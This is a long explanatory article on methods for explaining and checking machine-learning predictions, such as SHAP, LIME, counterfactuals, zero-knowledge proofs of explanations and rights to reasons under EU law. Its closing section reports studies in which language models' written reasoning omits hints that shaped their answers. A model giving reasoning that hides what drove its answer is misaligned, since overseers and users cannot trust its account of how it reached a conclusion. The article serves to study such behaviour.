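The simplest heat map for an image comes from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. The software runs the image through the network to get the score for one label, such as "husky". It then works backwards through the layers to calculate ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ for each pixel and colours the pixel by the size of the result.

A gradient describes only how a prediction responds to tiny changes in the input. Suppose a third loan model predicts a 10% risk for debts up to 20% of income. Above that, the risk rises steadily to 70% at debts of 40% and stays there. For an applicant with debts at 45%, the gradient is zero because debts of 44% and 46% give the same risk. Yet this applicant's risk is 60 percentage points higher than it would be without debts.

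Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

With a baseline of no debts, the result is 60 points. The applicant can't learn from this figure that cutting debts from 45% to 41% would achieve nothing. In images, the usual baseline is entirely black, so black pixels always receive zero, because *x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ is zero, even if the network recognised a crow by its black feathers.

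Grad-CAM, one of the methods in the bird study by Kim and colleagues, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer holds many small grids, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The grids are often only 7 by 7 cells, so a bright area shows roughly where patterns favouring the label occurred, but not what the patterns were.

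### Counterfactual explanations

A tester can find a counterfactual for one input by repeated halving, as in the earlier search for the debt level at which the bank would lend. With several inputs, a program has to search for a record *x*′ that is close to the applicant's and gets the desired output. If the program can compute gradients, it can start from the applicant's record and adjust it step by step to minimise

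λ × (*f*(*x*′) − target)² + distance(*x*, *x*′)

where λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close. Otherwise, it can try random changes and keep the best ones.

In the model with the 70% risk, two counterfactuals are equally close: removing the late payments or removing the high debts would each lower the risk to 20%. With finer inputs, the bank has to decide whether having one fewer late payment is a smaller change than cutting debts by 5% of income, and this choice determines which suggestion the applicant receives.

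A counterfactual is easy to check because it describes the model's output for only one altered record. Anyone who can query the model can confirm that output by submitting the record once. Confirming that no record closer to the original would also work is much harder. A counterfactual also doesn't show how the model treats other records. If the predicted risk rises again at some lower level of debt, an applicant who pays off more than the counterfactual specified could be refused.

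### Explanations with a proof

A logic-based explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. For the refused applicant, the set must contain both late payments and high debts, since neither alone takes the risk above 50%. An applicant with neither has two separate sufficient reasons for getting a loan. Having no late payments is enough because the risk then cannot exceed 20%, and having no high debts is also enough.

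A program can find such a set by elimination:

1. Fix every input at the applicant's value.
2. Free one input, then have a solver search for any values of the free inputs that would change the decision.
3. If the solver proves that there are none, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for each remaining input.

The inputs that are still fixed at the end guarantee the decision, and freeing any one of them would break the guarantee. The set may depend on the order in which the program tries the inputs, and another set may be smaller.

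The main drawback is the solver's computing time. With more than a few dozen inputs, trying every combination of values for the free inputs would take far too long, as would testing every possible record. A solver with access to the model's internals avoids most of this work by ruling out many combinations at once. The check is quick for a single decision tree, but for neural networks the problem is NP-hard, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

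The guarantee also covers records that could never occur, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in a job, which can make the sets too long to be useful. A method called Anchors needs less computation. It searches for a short rule that holds for, say, 95% of sampled records, but this gives the user an estimate instead of a proof.

Sufficient reasons can expose wrong rankings of the inputs, although they do not themselves rank the inputs or measure their effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites work by Huang and Marques-Silva showing that SHAP can misrank the inputs of models that take only yes-or-no inputs.

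### Judging an explanation by eye

Developers often judge a heat map by whether it looks plausible. Suppose a network correctly labels a husky and the map highlights the snow behind the dog. Either the network relied on the snow or the map is wrong, and the picture doesn't show which. A map that highlights the dog is no more reliable, because a faulty method could produce it for a network that relied on the snow. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) considers the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed explanation. Judging by plausibility leads to the right conclusion in only one of them.

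Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but the field has no agreed standard. Evaluation is less thorough in practice than in the literature. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it.

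### Repeating the explanation

The easiest test is to run the explanation software twice on the same prediction, using a different seed (the number that starts the random generator) each time. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so the results will differ slightly. A bank that always uses the same seed will get identical explanations and won't notice this variation.

Patel ran this test on a random forest that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Across 120 people, the typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. A correlation of 1 means both runs ranked the inputs in the same order. The three most important inputs typically stayed the same with both methods.

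Patel also rounded people's ages to a few values before passing them to the forest. With three age bands of equal width, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. But for 94%, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than it normally does when the software is rerun. Some of this change is legitimate, because the forest did receive a different age. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, so a customer can rely more on a list of the top three factors than on the exact numbers beside them.

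Passing this test proves only that there is little random noise. A program that blamed late payments for every refusal would pass perfectly.

### Comparing methods

A user can also explain the same prediction with two methods and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

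Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into measures of how much two explanations agree. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position in both. If one method's top three inputs are late payments, debts and years in the job, in that order, and another's are debts, late payments and income, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero.

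They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which ones they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The usual measure of agreement between two heat maps is the area that both highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad) found that this overlap was often below 0.4 between Grad-CAM and LIME on a standard set of photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study on blood smears, reported an average overlap of 0.58 between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For one detection in that study, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining flaw at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite and SHAP spread its values over the whole area.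 A technician who saw only the LIME map would have had no reason to look for the flaw.

Explanations can conflict even when all of them are correct. For the loan applicant, correct methods gave the debts 0, 30, 37 or 46 points, depending on the settings. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to choices that users rarely see, including the reference, how to represent a missing input and the size of the neighbourhood. A tester should count a conflict as a fault only if both methods explain the same output and, where they use a reference, use the same one.

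Agreement between methods also has limits as evidence. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanations on German credit data, treats agreement as a sign that a result is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. Agreement may not show even that much, because methods can share a weakness. On the two-factor model, SHAP and wide-neighbourhood LIME both give a figure of 30 points, which would mislead an applicant who wanted to know the effect of paying off the debts. Agreement also doesn't protect users from a dishonest developer, who can build a model whose explanations hide what it uses.

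### Randomising the weights

An auditor with access to a network's weights can test whether a heat map describes what the network has learned by replacing the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and computing the map again. If the map does describe what the network has learned, it should change.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the layers, stayed almost the same even after the upper layers had lost everything they had learned. These maps mostly traced edges in the image. They looked convincing because a dog is recognizable from its edges, but they showed little about why the network chose its label.

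The test can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them. The auditor also needs white-box access. A user who can only request heat maps can run a weaker test by requesting the map for a label that the model rejected. If it looks the same as the map for the chosen label, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute, the maps do not explain the choice.

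### Trying the method on a glass box

A tester can also apply an explanation method to a model whose workings are already known. The three-line scorecard from the earlier section gives 2 points for late payments and 1 for high debts, and each point adds the same amount to the log-odds. When SHAP compares an applicant who has both with one who has neither but the same time in the job, it should return exactly 2 for late payments and 1 for high debts on the log-odds scale. If it doesn't, the software or its settings are wrong.

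On the probability scale, the correct answer is different. The risk is 12% with neither factor, 50% with late payments only, 27% with high debts only and 73% with both. Averaging over the two orders in which the factors can be added gives 42 percentage points for the late payments and 19 for the debts, a ratio of 2.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A tester who did not know which scale the software used might report a fault that doesn't exist.

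This kind of test catches real errors. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that the standard LIME program stores two copies of its coefficients for numerical predictions, one with the signs reversed. The obvious way to read the coefficients returns the reversed copy, so every factor that raises the prediction appears to lower it. They now check for this error by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input and confirming that the coefficient is positive.

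A method that works on a scorecard may still mislead on a network in which inputs interact, so the test is more informative if the glass box also contains interactions, as the model with the 70% risk does.

### Deleting inputs

In a deletion test, the tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and watches the output. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change more than it does when the tester removes random inputs. The tester usually removes an input by replacing it with a typical value, or with a grey patch in an image.

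On the two-factor model, the first deletion lowers the risk by 50 points and the second by 10, whichever factor is deleted first, but both Shapley values are 30. Someone who expected each deletion to match its Shapley value would wrongly conclude that SHAP was wrong. Comparing sets of inputs is a fairer test. Faithfulness correlation, a common measure, replaces many random groups of inputs and checks whether the output changes most for the groups with the largest total attribution.

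Deletion can also produce records unlike anything in the training data. If a network's score for "husky" drops sharply when a grey square covers the dog's face, the face may have mattered, or the network may respond erratically to grey squares. Retraining the model without the deleted inputs avoids this problem, but then the tester is studying a different model from the one that made the prediction.

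*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares pairs of similarly accurate models and checks whether their explanations correctly indicate how the models respond to altered inputs. Of the pairs to which the test applied, about 14% failed, with little difference between LIME and SHAP. The explanations usually identified the top inputs correctly, but an applicant who has to act on a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

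### Rebuilding the predictions

If an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer turned this idea into a test in September 2026. For SHAP, it works like this:

1. Compute the SHAP values for many training cases.
2. For each input, sort the cases into 20 bins by the input's value and average the SHAP values in each bin. This gives one curve per input.
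3. For a new case, read off the height of each curve, add the heights together and add a constant.
4. Compare the total with the black box's prediction, or with the true outcome.

They applied this to 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. They also tested LIME and two methods that produce curves directly, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE). A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction if everyone had a given value of one input. ALE builds its curve from small changes within the range where data exist.

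| Predictor | AUC against true outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves also reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' own predictions, compared with 54% for LIME. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the rebuilt predictors did worse than a constant guess, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain. LIME scored poorly partly because its coefficients are systematically too small. Rescaling its curves raised its score from 54% to 76%.

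Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's case for readable models, since a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still see nearly as much as an additive model would show. But an additive model's curves are its whole calculation, whereas curves rebuilt from SHAP leave out whatever the black box does with combinations of inputs. The user cannot tell from the SHAP curves which predictions depend on such combinations.

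In the two-factor loan model, curves rebuilt from SHAP match the model well overall but can still mislead an applicant. If borrowers are spread evenly over the model's four rows, the curves give risks of 0%, 30%, 30% and 60%, while the model gives 10%, 20%, 20% and 70%. The curves reproduce 82% of the variation in the model's predictions, rank the borrowers in the same order and lead to the same decisions. But an applicant who read them would conclude that removing the debts lowers the risk by 30 points, when in the model it lowers the risk by 50.

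Another limit of the test is that it scores average curves over many people, so a high score does not show that the explanation of any one prediction is accurate. Describing interactions cannot raise an explanation's score, and an explanation that uses forty inputs could score well even if no one could follow it. The ranking of methods also depends on the data. In simulations with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, which is provably the best additive summary in that case. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded one real dataset on which partial dependence had failed badly for one of the models.

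They used the same curves to test other measures of explanation quality. They damaged each explanation on purpose and counted how often a measure still preferred the intact version:

| Measure | Intact preferred to mildly noisy | Intact preferred to shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity (stability under small input changes) | 96% | 96% |
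| Infidelity (match to the effect of small input changes) | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% |

A coin flip would score 50%. Explanations score better on sparseness and complexity when they concentrate on a few inputs, and damaged explanations are often more concentrated than intact ones. If a vendor advertises a good sparseness score, users can conclude that its explanations are short but not that they are faithful.

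People can take the place of the rebuilt predictor and guess the model's output after reading explanations. Such studies are expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models given no explanations, only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, matched the black box's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Hiding the label names created another problem, because explanations could then score well simply by revealing them. Testing whether explanations help human users still requires experiments with people.

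### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two recent theorems set limits that better software cannot remove. They concern different problems.

Caraker and colleagues study rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model. They prove that if some inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the developer retrains, and complete, meaning it has no ties. Retraining can produce two models that rely on different members of a correlated pair, like the debt and card scorecards. A stable and complete ranking must put the same one of the two inputs above the other for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. The proof, which they checked by computer, assumes only that two such models can arise. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that even models that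 make the same predictions can receive different SHAP values.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the importance scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. The average gives a stable description of what models trained on the data tend to rely on, but it may not describe the particular model that refused the applicant. Although the theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for that model, it means that next year's refusal letter may give a different main reason even if neither the data nor the applicant has changed.

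The other theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), bears more directly on a single prediction. It concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

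Suppose an auditor has to decide from the attribution alone whether the predicted risk rises or falls as the applicant's debts increase slightly. Let *p* be the auditor's chance of being right about the hardest model in which it rises, and *q* the chance for the hardest model in which it falls. The theorem states that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves *p* + *q* = 1, so in this worst-case sense the attribution is no better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to an input at all.

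If a model uses only debts, completeness fixes their attribution at the applicant's risk minus the average risk of the reference cases. Whether the curve relating debt to risk rises or falls near the applicant's debts, changing it at other debt levels can shift the average enough to produce the desired attribution. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that more debt raises the risk, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that debt makes no difference.

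The proof assumes that some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true, and that the class of possible models includes curves that bend freely outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. SHAP answers the question correctly for linear models, which do not meet it. The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows nothing else about the model. It does not prove that SHAP misleads on any particular trained network, because training may rarely produce such curves.

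Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because those networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method was near chance.

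They conclude that users should decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The loan applicant's question, which the attribution of 30 points could not settle, takes only one more query. Given the same record without the high debts, the model returns 20%.

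## Checking a prediction when the owner keeps the model secret

One more query would settle the applicant's question about debts, but a bank doesn't have to allow it. Suppose the bank uses the three-line scorecard from earlier, keeps it secret, and sends a letter that gives the late payments as the main reason for the refusal. Anyone who had the scorecard could check it by hand, but the applicant has only the letter. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a lender has a motive to send an explanation that nobody can contest, because an applicant could use an accurate account of how the model works to prove discrimination in court.

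The bank could make its decisions with one model and write its letters with a more presentable one, or change the model after an audit. It could also try several explanation settings and send the most convenient result without printing a wrong number, because correct methods can give the same factor very different scores, as they did on the two-factor loan model. People can sometimes detect this by comparing many predictions and explanations, but an applicant usually has only one of each.

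### Commitments

Cryptography offers a partial solution, called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank puts its model inside and can't change it afterwards, and nobody else can look in. One way to make a commitment is with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code or find two files with the same code.

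1. The bank writes the model's weights into a file and adds a long random number, which stops outsiders from guessing a small model and confirming the guess.
2. It computes the code for the whole file.
3. It publishes the code before it takes any applications.

If the bank later changes one weight, the file no longer matches the code. In a dispute, the bank can give the file to a court, and the court's expert can recompute the code and then the applicant's 73%, but this doesn't help an applicant who can't get the file opened.

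### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. A friend wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. The holder hides both balls, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. A friend who sees the colours is always right, while someone who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right each time and less than one chance in a million of getting through 20 rounds.

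For a loan, the statement is "the committed model gives this applicant a risk of 73%". The proof works roughly like this:

1. The bank and the applicant agree on the calculation as a long list of simple steps, with blanks where the numbers go.
2. The bank fills in the blanks, including the secret weights, and commits to the completed list.
3. Software turns the list into an equation between two polynomials. If every step is right, the two sides are equal everywhere. If any step is wrong, they are different polynomials, which can be equal at only a limited number of points.
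4. A hash function picks a point that the bank can't choose or predict, and the bank shows that the two sides are equal there. Random numbers mask the values it reveals, so the weights stay hidden.

Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. In Yadav and colleagues' system, the list has 262,144 rows and there are more than 10⁷⁰ points to pick from, so a false list has practically no chance of passing. The applicant still learns the prediction and whatever it reveals about the model.

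### Proving an explanation

ExpProof applies these tools to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs around one case. The lender first commits to the model's weights. It publishes the model's architecture (for example, the number and size of a network's layers) and either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too. Each applicant then receives a prediction, an explanation and a proof, and the applicant's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

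LIME creates altered copies of the applicant's record at random, so a dishonest lender could keep drawing new samples until one produced an explanation it liked. To prevent this, the lender commits to a random number in advance and the applicant sends another with the application. The sum of the two determines the sample, so neither side controls it.

Fitting the linear model takes many steps, and proving them all would be slow, so ExpProof proves only that the result is close to the best possible one. For this kind of problem, the lender can calculate a lower limit on the error of any linear model (strictly, the error plus a penalty for large coefficients). If the limit is 0.411 and the reported model scores 0.412, no other linear model can beat it by more than 0.001.

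Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. Each explanation used 300 altered copies and reported five inputs. Across the versions of ordinary LIME, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes.

They also built BorderLIME for applicants far from the point where the decision changes. If every altered copy leads to a refusal, LIME has nothing useful to report. BorderLIME searches outwards in several directions for the nearest record that gets the other decision, and runs LIME there. Its explanations matched the network's decisions at least as well as ordinary LIME's, but the proofs cost more:

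| | LIME | BorderLIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

A few minutes is a reasonable wait for a loan decision, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights, and the random forests had five or six trees instead of the usual hundreds. Mistral's Large 4 has one trillion weights, more than a billion times as many as these networks. The proof software also can't handle ordinary decimals, and rounding the networks' weights to four places lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

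### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows the applicant that the committed model produced this output from this record. To know that the bank uses the same model for other applicants, the applicant also needs to know that everyone received the same commitment, so the bank has to publish the commitment.

ExpProof gives weaker assurance about the reasons for a prediction. The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but a correct LIME explanation can still fit the model badly. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a lender can train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations while its predictions remain biased. Committing to the model doesn't rule this out, so the lender would also have to prove how it trained the model. Cryptographers have built proofs of training and proofs that a secret model meets a stated standard of accuracy or fairness, but ExpProof includes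 neither.

The proof also does not establish that the inputs are true. If a clerk types 45% instead of 35%, the proof will still be valid, but for the wrong record. In ExpProof the customer supplies the record and can check it for such mistakes, but a real lender often adds data from a credit agency, and the applicant would need to see that data too. The bank's decision can also differ from the prediction, for example if a loan officer overrules it.

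### Reasons that are faithful but incomplete

A lender could instead use a readable model, keep it secret and disclose one true reason for each refusal. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to do this with decision sets. A decision set is a collection of rules, each with one or more conditions. Here, the model refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. Decision trees, rule lists and additive models with step-shaped curves, including scorecards, can all be written as decision sets.

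The obvious reason to report is the rule that applied. Lenders worry that complete rules would give away too much of a valuable model, so Zhong and colleagues let them add other conditions that are true of the applicant. If *r* is the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant meets, and *e* is the set of conditions in the letter, the explanation counts as faithful when

*r* ⊆ *e*

In their example, the rule is "income under 5,000", but the lender may report "income under 5,000 and age 20 or less". The method chooses the extra conditions so that the reported reason covers as few past cases as possible without exceeding a length limit.

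Zhong and colleagues argue that this is faithful because the lender could have split the rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any predictions. The letter would then quote one of the model's rules in full.

Suppose a 19-year-old with an income of 4,000 receives this letter. If the letter is accurate, the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. Someone could disprove this by finding another 19-year-old with an income of 4,000 whom the same model accepted. An acceptance by a loan officer who overruled the model would not count.

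The applicant can't conclude that age affected the refusal, because they would be refused again at 21 with the same income. They also can't conclude that a higher income would be enough, because another rule, such as one against lending to the unemployed, might apply to them too. The method is only required to give one reason, and Zhong and colleagues say the letter should warn that there may be others.

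The argument about splitting rules is logically correct, but most people who read "age 20 or less" in a refusal letter will think that their age counted against them. The sufficient reasons described earlier avoid this problem because the procedure for finding them drops every condition that the guarantee doesn't need. A lender that wants to hide its exact rules could at least tell the applicant one change that would have led to a loan, though this would reveal a little more about the rules.

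The applicant also has to trust the lender that the rule exists. The lender could remove that doubt with a zero-knowledge proof, by committing to its decision set and proving that one of the rules contains only conditions listed in the letter. This should take much less computation than proving a LIME explanation, since it doesn't involve making altered copies of the input or fitting a model to them.

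### Legal rights to reasons

In 2022, Rohit Chopra, then director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives every applicant refused credit the right to a specific explanation, even if the company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. Zhong and colleagues quote his statement and conclude that an explanation must reveal the reasoning the model actually used. By that standard, a lender whose model ignores age would have trouble defending a refusal letter that mentions age. The bureau may apply the Act differently now.

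The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to give her that information, and a second Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

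According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable form may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Telling the loan applicant "with debts at 40% of income, you would have received the loan" would therefore probably help to meet the standard, while giving her a page of network weights would not. A letter that mentions age when the model ignores it looks doubtful under this standard too, because it misleads her about which data the lender used.

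A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in general just because a trade secret is at stake. The customer may never see the model, but the authority or court can compare it with the lender's explanation. If the lender had published a commitment to its model before the refusal, the authority could also confirm that it received the same model.

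The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output. This helps a bank that buys a scoring model but doesn't directly help the bank's customers. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, people affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies even when a human takes part in making the decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR right leaves out. Where another EU law already provides the same right, that law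 applies instead.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that "meaningful" should mean the same in Article 86 as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. BEUC wants official guidelines to confirm this, because otherwise companies could satisfy the article with a formality that doesn't help anyone recognise a violation or make a complaint.

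In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

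Under the amended rule on older systems, the AI Act applies to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. The exceptions are the Act's outright prohibitions and a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. On this wording, a private bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to answer a request under Article 86. Its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR, but only if the bank leaves the decision entirely to the machine.

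## Checking the answer of a language model

Suppose the loan applicant, who lives in the EU, asks a chatbot whether the bank has to explain its refusal. The chatbot answers yes and provides written reasoning, two links and a statement of 90% confidence. The reasoning has three steps: the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions, the bank used a scoring model, and so the bank has to explain.

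The applicant can use the reasoning, the links and the confidence figure as checks, but none of them shows the model's calculation. A language model generates text in small pieces, each roughly a word long. For each piece, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can produce different answers, so the applicant can't confirm which model answered by asking it again.

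### Is the argument valid?

Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought or a trace, is text that a model generates before it gives its answer. Whether this text is a valid argument for the answer is a separate question from whether the model reached the answer that way. A model could retrieve an answer from its training data and add a valid argument for it, or it could follow exactly the steps it wrote and make a mistake in one of them.

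A careful reader can check validity if the reasoning is visible. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that chat products often summarise or hide the reasoning. In the study, nine experienced users read a reasoning trace that contained errors. They found it long and repetitive, and lost track of which premises led to which conclusions when later passages corrected earlier ones.

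Chen and colleagues built a tool that splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates the logical steps into formulas that a solver can test. In their example, a model calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is correct, but Hubble was launched in 1990. The tool relies on language models to split and translate the trace, so users still have to review what it flags.

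Reasoning traces that help a model may be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated four kinds of trace, with 25 assigned to each. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, the lowest of the four, and readers found them by far the most demanding. Yet training on these traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models tested. Short summaries were much easier to read, but a summary is one step further removed from whatever the model did.

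Ordinary prose is hard to check by computer, so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school arithmetic problems, for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained a small language model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
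| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

On the hardest problems, just over half of these invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic. Nearly all of those failed because a step used the wrong quantity, which can still lead to the right answer. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the model should start from the number of glands. If it starts from the number of manatees instead, the step makes no sense, but the answer is still right because both numbers are 21.

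A flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. On the hardest problems, the model produced 2,470 invalid traces but only 1,720 wrong answers, so at least 750 of the invalid traces, or 30%, ended in a correct answer. A valid argument is stronger evidence, because if its premises are true, its conclusion is true however the model arrived at it. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to large chatbots, since their model had only 124 million weights and was trained only on these problems.

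### Is this how the answer arose?

The same study also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, the words in the first 30% of the sentences were scrambled. The model trained on these traces wrote scrambled text too, and none of its traces passed the check, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems. A model trained to answer without a trace solved 25%. Text can evidently help a model reach an answer even when no one could follow it as an argument.

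These experiments did not measure faithfulness, which requires a different test:

1. Ask the model a question.
2. Ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, and does so reliably, the hint made the difference.
4. Look for the hint in the written reasoning.

A language model's written reasoning often omits a hint that influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers reordered the answer choices to favour one option. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that option, but their written reasoning never mentioned the order. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on models that had learned through trial and error to reason at length. When these models relied on a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

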